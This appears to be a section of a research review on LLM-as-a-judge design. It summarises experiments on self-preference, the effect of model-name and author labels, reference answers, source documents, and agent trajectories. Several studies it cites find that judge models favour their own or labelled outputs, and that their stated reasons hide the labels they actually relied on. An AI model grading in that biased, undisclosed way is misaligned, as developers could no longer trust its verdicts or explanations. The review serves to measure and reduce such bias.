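Other studies use an outside standard from the start. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with gold judgments. When Llama 3.1 8B judged its German–English translations against those of Qwen 2.5 7B, the gap between its scores and the gold judgments was 2.5%. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) uses reading-comprehension questions with known answers. DeepSeek-V3 judged itself the winner in 73% of its comparisons with other models, but it won 66% according to the answer key.

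### What happened when the medical judges saw names

Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions, this time labelling every answer with the name of the model that wrote it. On those questions, self-preference was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown, so hiding the names did not remove it. Showing them probably reduced it slightly, as the confidence interval for the 0.09 difference runs from 0.04 to 0.15. Only Claude Opus 5's change remained significant after correction for testing eight judges.

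The rubric does not explain the bias either. When the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality, with no criteria, the bias was 1.26 places. Seven of the eight judges still clearly favoured their own answers, and the exception, Qwen 3.8 27B, had the smallest bias to begin with. In a separate test on 200 simulated patient consultations, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

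Names may still affect these judges, because answer rank bias detects a name effect only if a model reacts to its own name differently from the way other models react to it. If the name "Claude Opus 5" moved an answer up one place with every judge, the bias would stay the same, but the benchmark's ranking of the eight systems would change. Measuring a name's effect on a verdict requires changing the name while keeping the answer the same.

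### False labels on unchanged answers

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested how invented labels affect an LLM judge's choice between two human-written texts. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. After each pair they added invented statements, for example that the first answer dated from 2025 and the second from 1950, and then swapped them. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and 42% when it was labelled 1950, a shift of 30 percentage points. Labelling one answer as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source produced a shift of 18 points. On the stories, labelling one text "human" and the other "LLM" shifted GPT-4o's choices by 16 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 22.

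A follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), extended the method to six judges and added labels for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. These are its shifts on the stories, in percentage points towards the label named first:

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over LLM | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
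| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |

Gender labels shifted verdicts by at most 6 points, in no consistent direction, and ethnicity labels had only a slightly larger effect. These figures are net shifts, so verdicts that change in opposite directions cancel out. With 100 pairs, a 5-point shift is about five verdicts and could easily be chance, unlike a shift of 30 or 70 points. The two papers report identical date results for GPT-4o, so they are not independent evidence on that model.

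None of these judges is current, and sensitivity seems to fall as judges improve. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges with seven kinds of surface cue, including authorship. Unfavourable cues lowered scores by an average of 0.85 points out of 10 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 for GPT-4.1. In the breakdown by cue for Llama 3.1 8B, putting "GPT-2:" in front of an unchanged answer lowered its score by 0.38 points, while putting "GPT-4:" in front did not raise it. Attributing the answer to a disreputable author, such as an extremist, lowered the score by 0.94. If other judges behave the same way, visible names would hurt old or obscure systems more than they help famous ones.

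### Labels that name a model or company

The study that most appears to contradict Ansari and colleagues is also medical. In *Question Answering on Patient Medical Records with Private Fine-Tuned LLMs* (January 2025), Kothari and Gupta had GPT-4o compare GPT-4's answers to questions about synthetic patient records with those of fine-tuned Mistral models. With names hidden, GPT-4o gave GPT-4 only a few more wins than Claude Sonnet did as the judge. When they told GPT-4o which answers were GPT-4's, the win rate moved 13 points in GPT-4's favour.

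That result may reflect GPT-4o's bias towards a model it identified as itself, or the influence of GPT-4's reputation, which could affect any judge. Kothari and Gupta could have separated these explanations by showing the names to Claude Sonnet too, but they used Claude only for blind grading.

A model's reputation can affect scores. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) labelled texts with true and false model names and found that the label "Claude" raised scores from every judge, whoever had written the text, while "Gemini" lowered them. Gemini gave its own text low scores under its true name and added up to 21 points to text labelled "Claude", the opposite of self-preference. Changing the labels moved preference scores by up to 50 points, enough to reverse the rankings.

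To take reputation out of the comparison, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used only the labels "your own selection" and "another language model", without naming any model. Ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored sets of story ideas from 1 to 7. The "own" label raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points compared with the "other" label, depending on the criterion, and all ten judges moved in that direction. Judges' own work averaged 4.92 with the "own" label and 4.50 with the "other" label, while other models' work averaged 4.91 and 4.48. Even recent judges therefore give higher scores to work they are told is theirs, and a false label changes the scores about as much as a true one.

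*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4). Each agent had to pick the best of four answers to each question in a file. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. An unbiased agent would pick each name 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked "Claude 3 Opus" 37% of the time and "GPT-4o" 26%. Codex favoured "GPT-4o" on everyday questions but treated the two names equally on proofs. Both agents also preferred the names of more capable models, so part of this preference is a shortcut based on reputation. But the agents' own ratings of the named models' capabilities didn't explain the choice between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o.

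Model names may matter less when the answer can be checked. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) had seven judges score three models' answers to 58 questions, with and without the name of the model that wrote them. No judge graded its own answers. On the factual questions, nearly all the changes in score were below 1.5 points, and only one of 18 pairings of judge and answering model showed a significant change, about what chance would produce. On questions about the geopolitics of computer chips, GLM 5.1 scored the Indian model Sarvam M 7.0 points higher when it was named, and Qwen3 32B scored it 5.2 points higher.

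This pattern makes sense, since a judge that can't verify an answer has more reason to rely on its source. But the evidence for it is weak, because the groups of questions are small and the paper runs many significance tests without correcting for their number. The paper's formula also subtracts the named score from the anonymous one, so a positive gap should mean that the score fell after naming, but the text describes positive gaps as increases.

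### How often judges mention the label

In the experiment with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Marioriyad and colleagues found that none of the judges' explanations mentioned the label. The judges instead cited clarity, fluency or completeness, which makes their use of the label harder to detect.

Four of the six judges never mentioned the date labels on ELI5 answers, but Gemma 3 did so in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 in 57%. On the stories, Qwen3 mentioned dates only 5% of the time and Gemma 3 never did. Across all label types, Marioriyad and colleagues report that judges mentioned the labels in an average of 10% of explanations for ELI5 and 2% for the stories, where the shifts were larger. The prompt asked only for a brief reason, so some explanations may have omitted the labels merely for brevity. Still, Qwen3 mentioned education in just 13% of its explanations, despite a shift of 74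 points towards "educated" authors.

Mentioning a label doesn't prove that the judge used it. Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its ELI5 explanations, but its verdicts shifted by a net 3 points.

Betley and colleagues checked 250 runs per coding agent on each of two sets of questions, and none of the text shown to the user mentioned the labels or a possible bias. They did not check the agents' private reasoning or tool calls, which might have been more revealing. A developer who wants to know whether a judge uses names should therefore swap the names and count the changed verdicts, because the judge's explanations will usually not reveal this.

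Asking the judge to reason more may not reduce its bias towards a labelled source. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gave five open models pairs of summaries that came from the same model, but labelled one as written by an LLM and the other as written by an older machine-learning method. Showing the labels moved between 29% and 51% of the verdict probability towards the favoured label. With a chain-of-thought prompt, the shift was larger for every model, reaching 71% for Mistral.

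### Why hiding the name can leave the bias in place

The two groups of results fit together if a judge can favour its own answers because of either the name attached to them or the text itself, including its layout, usual phrases, cited evidence and omissions. The label experiments mostly remove the influence of the text by using answers from a single source or answers of matched quality, so the label is the main remaining influence on the verdict. In the medical study, each model wrote its own answers, so the other differences between them were still visible when the names were hidden. Adding the names then did little to change how a judge ranked its own answer against those of its peers.

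Betley and colleagues effectively blinded both agents, Claude Code and Codex, by telling them to load only the columns containing questions and answers, and the bias disappeared. It could disappear completely because one model had written every answer. A softer instruction, to load only the columns appropriate for a fair assessment, worked for Claude Code but not for Codex.

The best evidence for the second half comes from the blind part of Chae and colleagues' experiment, which removed prose style. Each model chose 20 story ideas from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, and the judges scored the selections. After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the estimated self-preference was 0.003 points, with a confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.06. Without these adjustments, some judges seemed biased. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections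 1.09 points above the others, and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher, but nearly every judge liked Kimi's selections.

That estimate leaves out two judges that gave almost everything the same two scores. With them included it is 0.18, but a statistical model that lets the effect differ between judges shows no significant self-preference among all ten. A simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance, so the selections did differ by model, but the judges didn't favour their own.

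With the same kind of control for quality, judges that weren't told who wrote an answer strongly preferred their own prose but showed no preference for their own choices from a list. Style is the most obvious explanation, but agreement with an answer's content could also contribute. Medical answers make factual claims, and a judge will tend to approve of answers whose claims match its own. Sets of story ideas contain far fewer claims for a judge to agree with.

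### Rewriting the answers

Mahbub and Feng tried changing the style of answers to hide who wrote them, using five open models as judges. They focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the competing answer was right. In these cases, judges that identified an answer as their own also tended to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.63. This doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, because the same familiar features could produce both.

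In the first test, a separate model replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges became worse at recognising their own answers and chose the correct rival answer more often. The same edits had much less effect on judges comparing other models' answers, and human raters found the two versions equally good across 500 examples, so damage to the answers was not the main reason. In a second test, restyling computer code without changing what it does also made judges more accurate.

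In a further experiment, the judge paraphrased the competing answer in its own style. This should have removed the stylistic difference between the two answers, but self-recognition and self-preference both rose. With style equal, the main difference left was what the answers claimed, and the judge picked the one it agreed with.

A third model could rewrite both answers in a neutral style, which would avoid making the rival's text look like the judge's. But a model that misreads a passage when answering is likely to misread it again when judging, and no edit that preserves the meaning can prevent that. The rewriter may also fix an error or introduce one, and the judge will then grade something the tested system didn't write. The results support using light edits to reduce self-preference, but not full paraphrasing to remove it.

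### Using judges from other model families

The simpler remedy is to keep a model from grading its own answers. A sibling model from the same family is a poor substitute. Ansari and colleagues compared judges from an answer's own family with judges from the other three families and found a bias of 1.27 places, close to the 1.22 they found when the judge was the model that wrote the answer. They caution that the family average includes that model, so it can't establish that siblings share the preference. But if the average weights both judges in a family equally, the bias would have fallen to about 0.6 had siblings not favoured each other's answers. A bias of 1.27 implies that they favoured each other's answers about as much as their own.

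Other recent studies also find family preference, though not always a large one. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to judge whether responses were acceptable. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each system's failure rate, it found that judges were modestly more lenient towards their own family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tests judges that grade descriptions of images, found a positive preference in nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) isolates family preference more cleanly because its judges never score their own outputs. It also records the probability each judge assigns to each answer's text, to test whether familiar wording accounts for the preference.

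A mixed panel dilutes the bias even if every model stays on it. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other judges gave them about 4.7. The average over all eight judges was 4.3, so the advantage fell from 2.94 places to 0.37. Dropping both OpenAI judges whenever an OpenAI answer is graded would remove the rest. But different sets of judges would then score different systems, and if the developer averages raw scores, leaving a strict judge out of one set would raise the average from that set. A regression like the one in *CAREBench* avoids this by estimating strictness, answer quality and family preference together.

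Blinding is still necessary when the judge comes from a different model family. The label "Claude" also raised the scores given by rival companies' models, and Llama 3.3 70B gave OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B an extra 1.56 points on political questions when the name was shown. Changing the judge's family also doesn't remove preferences that all the families share. Across the eight medical judges, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjusting for which model wrote it.

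## Experiments that change what else the judge can see

Hiding an author's name rarely removes information needed to check an answer. Deciding what else to show the judge is harder, because a reference answer, a source document or a record of an agent's steps can provide decisive evidence but can also lead the judge to the wrong verdict. The most useful experiments change one of these inputs and keep the judge, the answers and the rest of the prompt the same.

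### Reference answers

Showing the judge a reference answer may help when the judge doesn't know the right answer itself. But the reference may be wrong, or it may be only one of many good answers, in which case the judge may penalise harmless differences from it.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found both effects with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. One test used 310 news summaries from FRANK, a dataset in which people have labelled each sentence as factually right or wrong. The judge looked for errors with and without the source article, and with and without a human-written reference summary. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty sentences that the judge flags and the share of correct sentences that it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5.

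| Shown with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| Source article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Article and reference | 0.618 | 70% |

The reference didn't help on its own, and adding it to the article undid most of the article's benefit. With both, the judge found 93% of the faulty sentences, compared with 84% with only the article, but it also flagged far more correct ones. Kumar and colleagues think this happens because a reference summary covers only some of the article's facts, so a true sentence about any other fact looks unsupported. In the bread example, an answer that correctly added that salt slows yeast down would look unsupported for the same reason. Two repeats of the runs with a reference gave almost the same scores, so run-to-run variance doesn't explain the result.

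Giving the judge a reference answer helped a great deal on factual questions with one correct answer. Over 500 pairs of correct and incorrect answers, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with no supporting material, 0.852 with a background passage and 0.919 with the reference answer. Some of that gain is easy to get, because a correct answer largely repeats the reference. But the judge also caught slightly more of the wrong answers with the reference than with the passage (88% against 85%). All of these results come from one judge and one dataset of each kind.

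Flawed references can make scores less accurate even on questions with a definite answer. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five recent models mark 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions. The models were given no solution, the official solution or a deliberately false one. The official solution reduced marking errors and strengthened the judges' agreement with human markers. The false solution made errors larger than giving no solution did, but it left the rank order of the answers intact. A false reference could therefore badly distort a pass rate while affecting a ranking much less.

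Older judges often have the opposite problem and ignore the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against whichever reference the prompt contained, so they should have accepted answers that matched a wrong reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about chance level, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The ordinary version of Qwen3 30B lost 49 points, and the reasoning version lost 14. The fall nearly disappeared when the replacement matched what the judge already believed, so the judges could do the task but let their own knowledge override the reference. Detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning prompts didn't solve the problem.

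The plausibility of the replacements and the age of the judges help reconcile these two results. Random replacements can be absurd, such as a "best goalkeeper" who isn't a footballer, and GPT-4o lost only 22 points on the same questions when the replacements were plausible. The judges in the physics study are also newer, and GPT-5 followed even absurd references. Following the reference helps when it is right and the model's knowledge is out of date. But newer judges will probably also pass on more of the mistakes in their references, so developers have more reason to check those references.

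A developer without a trusted reference can ask a model to write one. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) has the judge answer the question first and then use its own answer as the reference. This helps the judge catch wrong answers when its own is right, but makes it penalise correct answers when its own is wrong. The 2023 maths test, in which GPT-4 graded better with a solution it had written earlier, is therefore a favourable case, because GPT-4 could solve some of the problems it misgraded. If the developer generates a new reference for each grading, its occasional mistakes add to the run-to-run variance, whereas any mistake in a saved and reused reference becomes bias.

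For open-ended tasks, *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) argues that earlier methods gained little from references because they gave the judge little guidance on using them. It instead instructs the judge to choose the answer that is closer to the reference in quality and content while still addressing the original instruction, which brought clear improvements. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the FRANK result, because a judge choosing between two answers can use the reference as a rough standard for both, while a judge looking for errors may treat every departure from the reference as a fault.

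### Source documents, questions and requirements

A judge can catch some errors only if it can read the source. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a chatbot replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't say. The judge graded this cautious answer three times without the passages and found nothing wrong. When it could read them, it pointed out that the first passage gave a price per square foot. Repeating the grading without the passages couldn't have revealed this error, because the judge would still have lacked the evidence.

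A more capable judge doesn't make up for a missing source document. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. The models' list prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17, but their balanced accuracies were all between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

Giving the judge a document reduced its false complaints only when the document was the right one. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, the judge made 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer with no document, 7.5 with the correct document, and 20.9 with a document from an unrelated question. The amount of text mattered less. Showing the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, preserved 98% of its ability to find errors and raised false complaints slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free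 answer. Placing the right source among as many as ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

Including the question in the prompt can make a judge less accurate when it has no source to check against. On the factual questions, removing it raised balanced accuracy by 0.145 and cut the share of correct answers flagged as wrong from 54% to 20%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to form its own answer and grade against that. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not be the whole cause. Few developers could leave the question out, because a judge needs it to tell whether an answer is relevant.

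Hiding a task's requirements from a judge can do more damage when a system acts on the judge's comments. Kumar and colleagues had two open models respond to instructions with constraints that a program can check, then revise their responses. The first drafts met 84% of the constraints. Revisions based on feedback from a judge that saw only the response met 70%. When the models were told to revise but given no feedback, they met 87%, and when given an exact list of the failed constraints, they met 90%. In an exploratory version, the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints, as could happen if a company kept them in a system prompt. Its feedback did nearly as much harm.

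### The final answer or the full response

A judge that sees only the final answer cannot give credit for fluent reasoning that leads to a wrong result. Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable RAG*, graded document-search systems this way. Their judges saw the question, the correct answer and the extracted final answer, but not the system's name.

Judging only the final answer suits questions with short, definite answers, but it gives full credit to lucky guesses. Suppose a system can solve 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. Its final answer will be right 70% of the time. That figure correctly measures how often the system gives the right answer, but it is 10 points too high as a measure of how often the system can solve the problem. A judge that reads the full response might detect the guesses, but persuasive, faulty reasoning could mislead it.

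The evidence on whether to show a judge the candidates' reasoning is mostly indirect. The reasoning probably misled GPT-4 in the maths test, but it stayed in the prompt throughout, so the test doesn't show what removing it would do. Earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite indicates that an agent's own account of its work can make it seem more successful to a judge even when its actions are unchanged. A direct test would have one judge grade the same responses with and without their reasoning, and compare the verdicts with both an answer key and expert marks for the reasoning.

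### Partial and full records of an agent's work

A judge can grade one step of an agent's work from the steps so far or from the full trajectory, which is the whole sequence of actions and observations. The full trajectory shows what the step led to, but it also lets the final outcome influence the verdict on that step. Grading from the steps so far prevents this, and it is the only option when the judge has to check a step before the agent continues.

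Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, tested how rankings of actions change when a judge sees more of the record. They used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. One of their judges, JEV, is a model that returns a probability instead of written text. It scored 2,849 actions from 167 trajectories for whether each action had helped to achieve the goal, and Liu and colleagues ranked the actions within each trajectory by score. Showing JEV the immediate result of an action moved actions by an average of 1.95 places, and showing it the full trajectory moved them by 3.30.

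These figures measure how much the judgments changed, not whether they improved. One trajectory gives some idea of what changed. The agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug away cold, took it out, heated it and put it back. JEV gave these scores to some of its steps:

| Action | Steps so far | With the immediate result | Full trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks around again for no reason | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
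| Puts the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Goes to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Opens the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heats the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The full trajectory raised the scores of the steps that made heating possible. Adding only the immediate result had made some scores worse, because it showed that the mug was in the cabinet but not that the agent would have to take it out again. Even with the full trajectory, JEV gave 0.60 to a step that the agent later had to undo.

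Training experiments test more directly whether the scores are useful. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on the household tasks, and it succeeded 72.8% of the time when its rewards were based on outcomes alone. They also trained it with JEV's scores added to the rewards. When JEV judged whether each action had helped, the model's success rate was 78.3% if JEV saw only the steps so far and 82.9% if it saw the full trajectory. When JEV instead estimated whether the task would succeed, the success rate was 79.0% with the steps so far and 69.3% with the full trajectory.

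This is probably because every action in a trajectory shares the same outcome. Once JEV could see how the task ended, the question about success had nearly the same answer at every step. On 462 full trajectories, JEV scored actions that completed a subgoal only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing when asked about success, but 0.36 higher when asked whether the action had helped.

The harm from the second question did not recur in a simulated online shop. Showing the judge the full trajectory there raised success from 66.6% to 71.4% with the question about helping, and from 67.7% to 68.3% with the question about success. Each figure averages three evaluation seeds, which doesn't account for differences between training runs, so small gaps may be chance.

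A longer record is useful only if it contains the fact in dispute. In a study of two web-browsing agents, Wang and colleagues describe a task that required clicking the product in the second row and second column of a page. Only one agent did so, but the judge rated both as probably successful. Earlier screenshots didn't make the requested position clear, but saved layout data did, and with it the judge told the two agents apart. In another task, missing evidence created a false difference between the agents. Both bought the right laptop, but the judge marked one purchase as wrong because the confirmation used a different product name. When the judge was given the page connecting the two names, it accepted both purchases.

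*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verdict can depend on files, databases or live web pages that the saved record doesn't capture. It describes judges that use tools to check such things directly.

### One criterion per call or all criteria together

When a judge scores several criteria in one call, a good impression on one may raise the scores on the others, which is known as a halo effect. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents grading software that makes a separate call for each criterion by default, to reduce halo effects and stop the judge from confusing criteria.

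Separate calls should also reduce run-to-run variance in the average over criteria. If there are m criteria with the same run variance, and c is the correlation between their run noise, then

variance of the average = run variance × (1 + (m − 1) × c) / m

Suppose there are five criteria, each with run noise of 0.6. With separate calls, c is zero and the average has a standard deviation of 0.27. If one call scores all five and c is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.46. However, separate calls require the judge to read the answer five times, and they won't fix the error if the judge misreads a passage the same way every time.

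The nearest controlled comparison changes how a judge divides its work within a single call. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had judges decide whether a reference fully supported, partly supported or did not support an answer. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. One prompt asked for a judgment of the whole answer against a rubric. The others asked the judge to list the claims in the answer and look for each in the reference, to list the claims in the reference and look for each in the answer, or to do both. These are the accuracies on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers each:

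| Judge | Whole answer | Claims in the answer | Claims in the reference | Both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0% | 77.8% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.5% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 69.8% | 55.0% | 86.8% | 75.5% |

Listing an answer's claims doesn't reveal what the answer leaves out, since every claim in an incomplete answer can be true. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers when it used this method. On a second dataset, where the bad answers stated common misconceptions, all four judges that Zhang tried were at least as accurate when they listed the answer's claims as when they judged the whole answer.

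The reference-based prompt did well partly because of how Zhang built the test. The complete answers were exact copies of the reference and the incomplete ones contained half of its parts, so checking the reference part by part nearly reproduces the labels. When Zhang relabelled 60 answers by a looser standard, listing the answer's claims did better than judging the answer as a whole. With the reference-based prompt, the judge also marked most of the supposedly complete model-written answers as incomplete. This resembles the FRANK result, in which a reference made the judge too strict about acceptable answers.

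Adding criteria to a prompt can help or hurt. Kumar and colleagues found that stating the requirements for an answer reduced false complaints by 3.59 per error-free answer, more than any other input they tested. But on the instruction-following task, a list of 25 types of error raised the share of errors found by 7.7 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 19 percentage points. A long list of possible faults may make the judge more likely to report one, whether or not it is there.

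### Other answers and earlier grades

A judge that grades each answer separately can miss a pattern across answers. *ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model playing a character from a novel changes as the character does. The model answers the same question at several stages of the story, and the judge scores each answer separately and then all of them together.

Suppose the character should refuse a request early in the book, hesitate in the middle and agree at the end. One model hesitates every time and scores 50, 100 and 50 out of 100. Another changes in the right direction but not far enough, and scores 60, 80 and 60. Both average 67, but a judge that sees all three answers together can tell that the first model's character never changes. However, when answers are graded together, each can affect the scores of the others, as position bias shows for pairs.

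Example answers with marks attached can correct a judge's strictness without improving how it ranks answers. Yeadon and colleagues had judges mark 55 scripts of five physics essays each. Without examples, the judges were harsher than the human markers. With marked examples in the prompt, their average came close to the human average, and their marks became less spread out than the human marks. But their ranking of the scripts was still almost unrelated to the human ranking. A developer who compared only the averages would think the examples had fixed the judge. Disagreement among the human markers may explain some of the mismatch in ranking.

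Marked examples do somewhat better on yes-or-no criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch used Gemini 3 Flash to make 819 decisions about chemistry answers, and adding five examples raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 wrong decisions but made 32 correct ones wrong. In a separate test on chatbot conversations, removing three examples lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 for GPT-5.4 nano, but raised it by 2.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each setting only once, so some of these small changes may be random variation between runs.

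Showing the judge an earlier grade for the same answer is riskier. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), the judge's accuracy over 219 cases fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the prompt included metadata with a wrong earlier label. The judge switched to that wrong label in 17 of the 167 cases it had originally got right. The layout of the metadata changed too, so the label may not have caused the whole fall. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the fall to 5.5 points. If a second grading is supposed to be an independent check, it is safest to hide the first grade.

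### Changing only the success rule

Judges can disagree about the same record because their instructions differ. Wang and colleagues used a fixed set of records from two agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL 72B, on 300 tasks and changed only the rule for success. Under one rule, the judge had to predict whether the agent had succeeded, choosing the more likely outcome if the record left doubt. Under the other, it had to decide whether the record supported the conclusion that the agent had completed the task.

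With the model Astra as the judge, the prediction rule gave success rates of 26.67% for Claude and 18.33% for Qwen, a lead of 8.33 points. The evidence rule gave 14.50% and 13.17%, a lead of 1.33 points. This reduction of 7.00 points (95% interval 3.67 to 10.50) persisted when Wang and colleagues reworded the instructions. On the same records, Claude's lead fell by only 1.17 points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 2.00 points with Kimi K2.5, and both intervals include zero.

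A version with three possible verdicts helps explain the difference. Astra found supported success at similar rates, in 14.3% of Claude's records and 13.0% of Qwen's. But it marked 23.2% of Claude's records as unresolved, compared with 12.7% of Qwen's. Claude therefore had more unresolved records, some of which the prediction rule could count as successes.

The right rule depends on the purpose. Claude led by 10.67 points when human experts graded the answers and by 0.67 when the benchmarks' automatic checks did. Repeating the gradings cannot settle which lead to report, because the rules measure different things. A developer whose judges disagree should therefore compare the judges' instructions before showing them more information.

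The table sets out what can go wrong when a developer shows or hides each input.

| Input | Error that showing it invites | Error that hiding it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Rejecting good answers that differ from it, or repeating its mistakes | Accepting wrong answers to questions the judge can't solve |
| Source document | More false complaints if it is the wrong document | Missing contradictions and flagging true statements |
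| Question | Grading against the judge's own guess | Accepting a true statement that doesn't answer the question |
| Reasoning in the answer | Accepting a wrong result because the reasoning is persuasive | Giving full credit for a lucky guess |
| Later steps of an agent's work | Scoring every step by the final outcome | Undervaluing steps that pay off later |
| Other criteria | Letting one impression affect several scores | Missing a problem that involves several criteria at once |
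| Other answers | Letting their order or quality affect the score | Missing repetition or inconsistency across a series |
| Earlier grade | Copying its mistake | Losing a useful warning from the first grader |

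## Experiments that separate gathering evidence from scoring

A judge that has the right material can still overlook part of it, which is one reason to make it list its evidence before scoring. Designers arrange the two steps in one of three ways:

- One call: the judge lists its evidence and gives its verdict in the same output.
- Two calls with source access: an extraction call lists the evidence, and a scoring call reads both the list and the original answer.
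- Two calls without source access: the scoring call reads only the list.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, uses one call, in which the judge writes down the final answer it found in the response, explains any meaningful difference from the correct answer, and then gives a yes or no. Hasson and colleagues use two calls, and their judge compares only the extracted final answer with the correct one, without seeing the response it came from. Reducing a response to a short record loses little when the final answer is a name or a date, but it is much harder to do for an essay or a piece of advice.

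A judge that reasons before it writes may already have picked a winner by the time it lists any evidence, even if its output puts the evidence before the verdict, as Singh (2026) points out in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*. Only separate calls for gathering evidence and scoring let a designer control what information the judge has when it decides.

### AutoSCORE

The best-known evidence for two calls with source access comes from marking school work. *AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) first turns the marking rubric into a form. One science question is worth up to 3 points, and full marks require a valid conclusion and two improvements to the experiment. Its form has a true-or-false field for the conclusion and other fields for improvements to the design and to the validity of the results.

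The extraction call reads the question, the rubric and the student's response, and fills in the form. The scoring call reads the completed form and the same three inputs, and returns a whole-number score. It can use the response to correct mistakes in the form.

Wang and colleagues used 6,656 student responses to compare AutoSCORE with a single call in which the same model scored each response directly from the rubric. The table gives quadratic weighted kappa with human scores, first for direct scoring and then for AutoSCORE.

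| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (three components) | 0.701 → 0.717 | 0.150 → 0.261 | 0.533 → 0.504 |
| Biology (counting key elements) | 0.681 → 0.743 | 0.087 → 0.063 | 0.704 → 0.660 |
| English (four components) | 0.540 → 0.629 | 0.354 → 0.447 | 0.422 → 0.490 |
| Essays (five components) | 0.251 → 0.344 | 0.135 → 0.193 | 0.428 → 0.575 |

Agreement rose in nine of the 12 cases, including all six on English and essays, where the judge has to weigh several components. In one English example, a student wrote that an author organised an article in parts, with an introduction to draw the reader in and then a change of tone. A human marker gave the answer 1 point. GPT-4o gave it 0 when scoring directly and 1 when using AutoSCORE, which had recorded both the method of organisation and the supporting details.

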